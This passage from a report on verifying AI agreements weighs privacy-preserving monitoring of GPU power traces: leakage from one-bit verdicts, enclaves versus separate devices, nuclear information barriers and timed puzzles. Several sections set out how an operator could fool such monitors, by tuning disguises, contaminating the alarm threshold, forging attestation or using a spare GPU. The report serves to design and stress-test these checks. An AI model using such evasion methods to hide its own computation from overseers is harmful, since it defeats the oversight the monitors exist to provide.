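or about 2 megabytes. A full day of recording from one GPU comes to about 34.5 gigabytes. A one-bit verdict every five seconds adds up to 17,280 bits a day, about 2 kilobytes.

At 17,280 bits a day, copying the 300 megabytes of weights in the small transformer described earlier would take about 380 years. Copying a 512-token prompt of roughly 9,000 bits would take about half a day, and a description of the architecture probably less than an hour. A low rate therefore protects the weights even from a dishonest program, but not the smaller secrets if the program can choose what each bit means.

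The verifier might also extract secrets with honest yes-or-no tests. Suppose the model has one of 1,024 known architectures. The first test checks whether the trace fits any architecture in the first half of the list, which leaves 512 candidates either way. Each later test halves the remaining candidates. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten tests leave a single architecture. With one verdict every five seconds, this would take 50 seconds if every answer were correct.

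The two sides must therefore fix the tests in advance, including any recordings the program uses for comparison. If the verifier could replace those recordings at will, it could use a test meant to check whether the GPU is doing its declared work to find out which model the GPU is running.

A fixed test leaks much less, because the answer is nearly always the same. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. An answer that is "yes" 0.6% of the time carries on average

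−0.006 log₂ 0.006 − 0.994 log₂ 0.994 ≈ 0.053 bits

or about 900 bits a day at one answer every five seconds. Some of that is chance, but some might reflect changes in what customers are doing. A single daily verdict would carry at most one bit, though the verifier might then learn of a violation a day late.

Fixing the tests in advance also helps a cheating operator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a pass-or-fail result leaves little room for stealing information, and that the operator could inspect the tests. But they warn that an operator who knows the tests can more easily find ways to pass them. It could try one disguise after another on its own GPUs until the detector missed the training. Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes a disguise this way.

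One compromise would be to publish the program but keep the detector's settings secret. The verifier would give the operator a hash of the settings before monitoring starts, so that the verifier couldn't change them after each verdict. The agreement would also have to limit how often the verifier could submit new settings, since ten changes might be enough to identify the architecture. This works less well for Kimpson's monitor because it learns from recordings of the operator's own GPU, and the operator could make similar recordings to build a close copy of the detector.

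### The GPU's own enclave or a separate device

The analysis could run inside the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues expect an enclave there to have direct access to useful measurements, such as counts of arithmetic operations, but the extra encryption and internal communication might slow the chip down. A separate component would avoid this slowdown and make it clearer which parts each side has to trust. No one yet knows how much of the chip's internal state a monitor needs to see, and O'Gara and colleagues caution that more access creates more ways for secrets to leak.

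Baker and colleagues agree that built-in features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing. Their main objection is that the same chip would run the work and check it. Manufacturers design AI chips for speed, and they cannot repair most hardware flaws after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices could be fitted to existing machines and designed mainly for security. But they would have to infer the chip's work from outside, and precise monitoring might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

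*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an intermediate design in which a small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it could read all the data going in and out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

A separate device seems clearly better for power traces. A current probe works without access to the chip's internal state, and an analysis program running on its own processor cannot reach the weights or prompts, even if it is badly written.

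A separate device also makes the operator less dependent on the enclave for secrecy. If the device is in the operator's building, everything it sends must leave through a cable the operator can watch. Cankaya and colleagues put an optical splitter on this cable, which gives the operator a copy of every outgoing hash. The operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving, but can't interfere with the verifier's copy. Another component evens out the timing so the device can't send a hidden message through delays. The same arrangement would work for verdicts. The operator would rely on the narrow cable to keep its secrets, and the enclave's main task would be to stop the operator from changing the answer.

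This works best when the data center's operator owns the model. A company that runs its model in someone else's data center is protected against the verifier, but the operator could still clamp its own probe around the cable.

### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A warhead's radiation can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement could reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. The United Kingdom and Norway jointly built a prototype.

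The warhead's owner must be sure that the device cannot leak information, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. Baker and colleagues recommend similar precautions for sensors in data centers. The parties would agree on a simple, open design, and the operator would scan the devices and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. Inspectors would read the results on site, accompanied by the operator's staff, as they do in nuclear facilities.

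Data centers are harder to inspect than warheads because AI companies regularly change their models and software, and each change may require a new reference measurement, or template. A warhead's design stays the same, so one good template can serve for years. A data center's operator also has much more scope than a warhead's owner to adapt its work to the test.

### Leaks, forgeries and blind monitors

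An enclave protects the verifier's recording of the current, but anyone else with a probe or antenna can still make another recording that contains the same information. An inspector who installs an approved sensor would be well placed to hide a second one, so the operator's staff have good reason to accompany inspectors and scan their equipment.

The reference recordings need as much protection as the live trace. Kimpson's method requires clean, labeled recordings of every declared workload, which someone trying to identify the model would also want. The enclave would have to make and store these recordings too. The detector built from them should also stay inside, because its settings reflect the same data.

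If nobody can look at the reference, it is hard to tell whether the operator has contaminated it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a test where the GPU ran training and inference side by side. The GPU could attest to what it is running while the enclave makes the reference, without revealing the model, but the verifier would again depend on the security of the operator's chip.

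A forged attestation report would make the verdict worthless. TEE.fail showed that attestation keys can be extracted, and an operator with such a key could run a program outside any enclave that always reports "no training". This deception is easier when the verifier sees only verdicts, because the operator has to fake one bit instead of 2 megabytes of plausible readings every five seconds. Keeping hashes of the signed recordings would help, because the operator would then have to produce a matching trace when challenged. A second monitor of a different design, perhaps on the power supply to the whole rack, would also help.

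Equipment that nobody has tampered with can also fail unnoticed. Kimpson described a monitor that missed every hidden training run but raised no false alarms, so its verdicts looked perfect. A verifier can check for this by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it, but that training has to resemble what an operator might hide. After Kimpson contaminated the threshold with those 90 seconds, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of the windows of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it only with such training would have declared it sound.

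The verifier could use these checks to spy. If it may feed stored recordings into the enclave to test the detector, it could submit one of a known model answering prompts. If the detector raises no alarm, the declared model is probably similar to the known one. With enough recordings, the verifier could search a list of candidate models. The two sides should therefore agree on the test recordings in advance, and probably allow only recordings of training.

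### Asking the GPU to solve a puzzle

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a method that produces no trace. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number and times the response. The GPU returns a short hash of its solution. If the answer is wrong or late, the GPU may be busy with something else, or the operator may have sent the puzzle to slower hardware.

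The proposal includes several kinds of puzzle. One requires many guesses in parallel, and another is a long chain of calculations that the GPU must do in order. A third uses large matrix multiplications to occupy the circuits that do most AI computation. A separate test checks whether data are in the GPU's own memory, which is much faster to read than memory elsewhere. The verifier averages the response times over many rounds and compares the average with a limit.

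The method needs neither an enclave nor a trusted sensor, and the verifier learns only a response time and a hash. But the puzzles use power and take computing time from customers. The paper offers the results as rough indicators, not proof. An operator might also keep a spare GPU of the same type to answer the puzzles while the other GPUs work.

Response times can leak information too. In the attack by Gu, Levine and colleagues, a program identified its neighbor's model by timing its own memory reads 5,000 times a second. Timing a few puzzles an hour would reveal far less. The puzzles might be most useful for checking the verdicts. For example, if a monitor reports that a GPU is idle, the GPU should solve a puzzle quickly.

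### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested. The parts of a verdict-only system are at very different stages of development.

| Part | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe and training detector | Tested on one GPU, with researchers able to see the raw trace | Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson |
| Enclave running code that two parties approve | Used with real secrets, though some code went unchecked; not used for power traces | Trask and colleagues |
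| Encrypted totals | Tested on 32 GPUs and in simulation, for performance data from willing users | McDougall and colleagues |
| Timed puzzles | Tested on GPUs, as rough indicators | *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* |
| Device that releases only hashes the operator can check | Designed for network traffic, not built | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Signed readings from tamper-resistant meters | Proposed | O'Gara and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |
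| Guarantee processor beside each AI chip | Proposed | *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* |

No published experiment appears to connect a signed sensor to an enclave that releases only a verdict. Secure meters inside the chip will probably take the longest to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips have them. A separate device could arrive sooner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

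A first prototype for power traces could use existing parts. Kimpson's probe and detector could feed an ordinary server with an enclave, and the enclave would release one verdict at a fixed time each day. One team could then try to hide training from the prototype, while another tried to identify the model from everything the prototype sent out.
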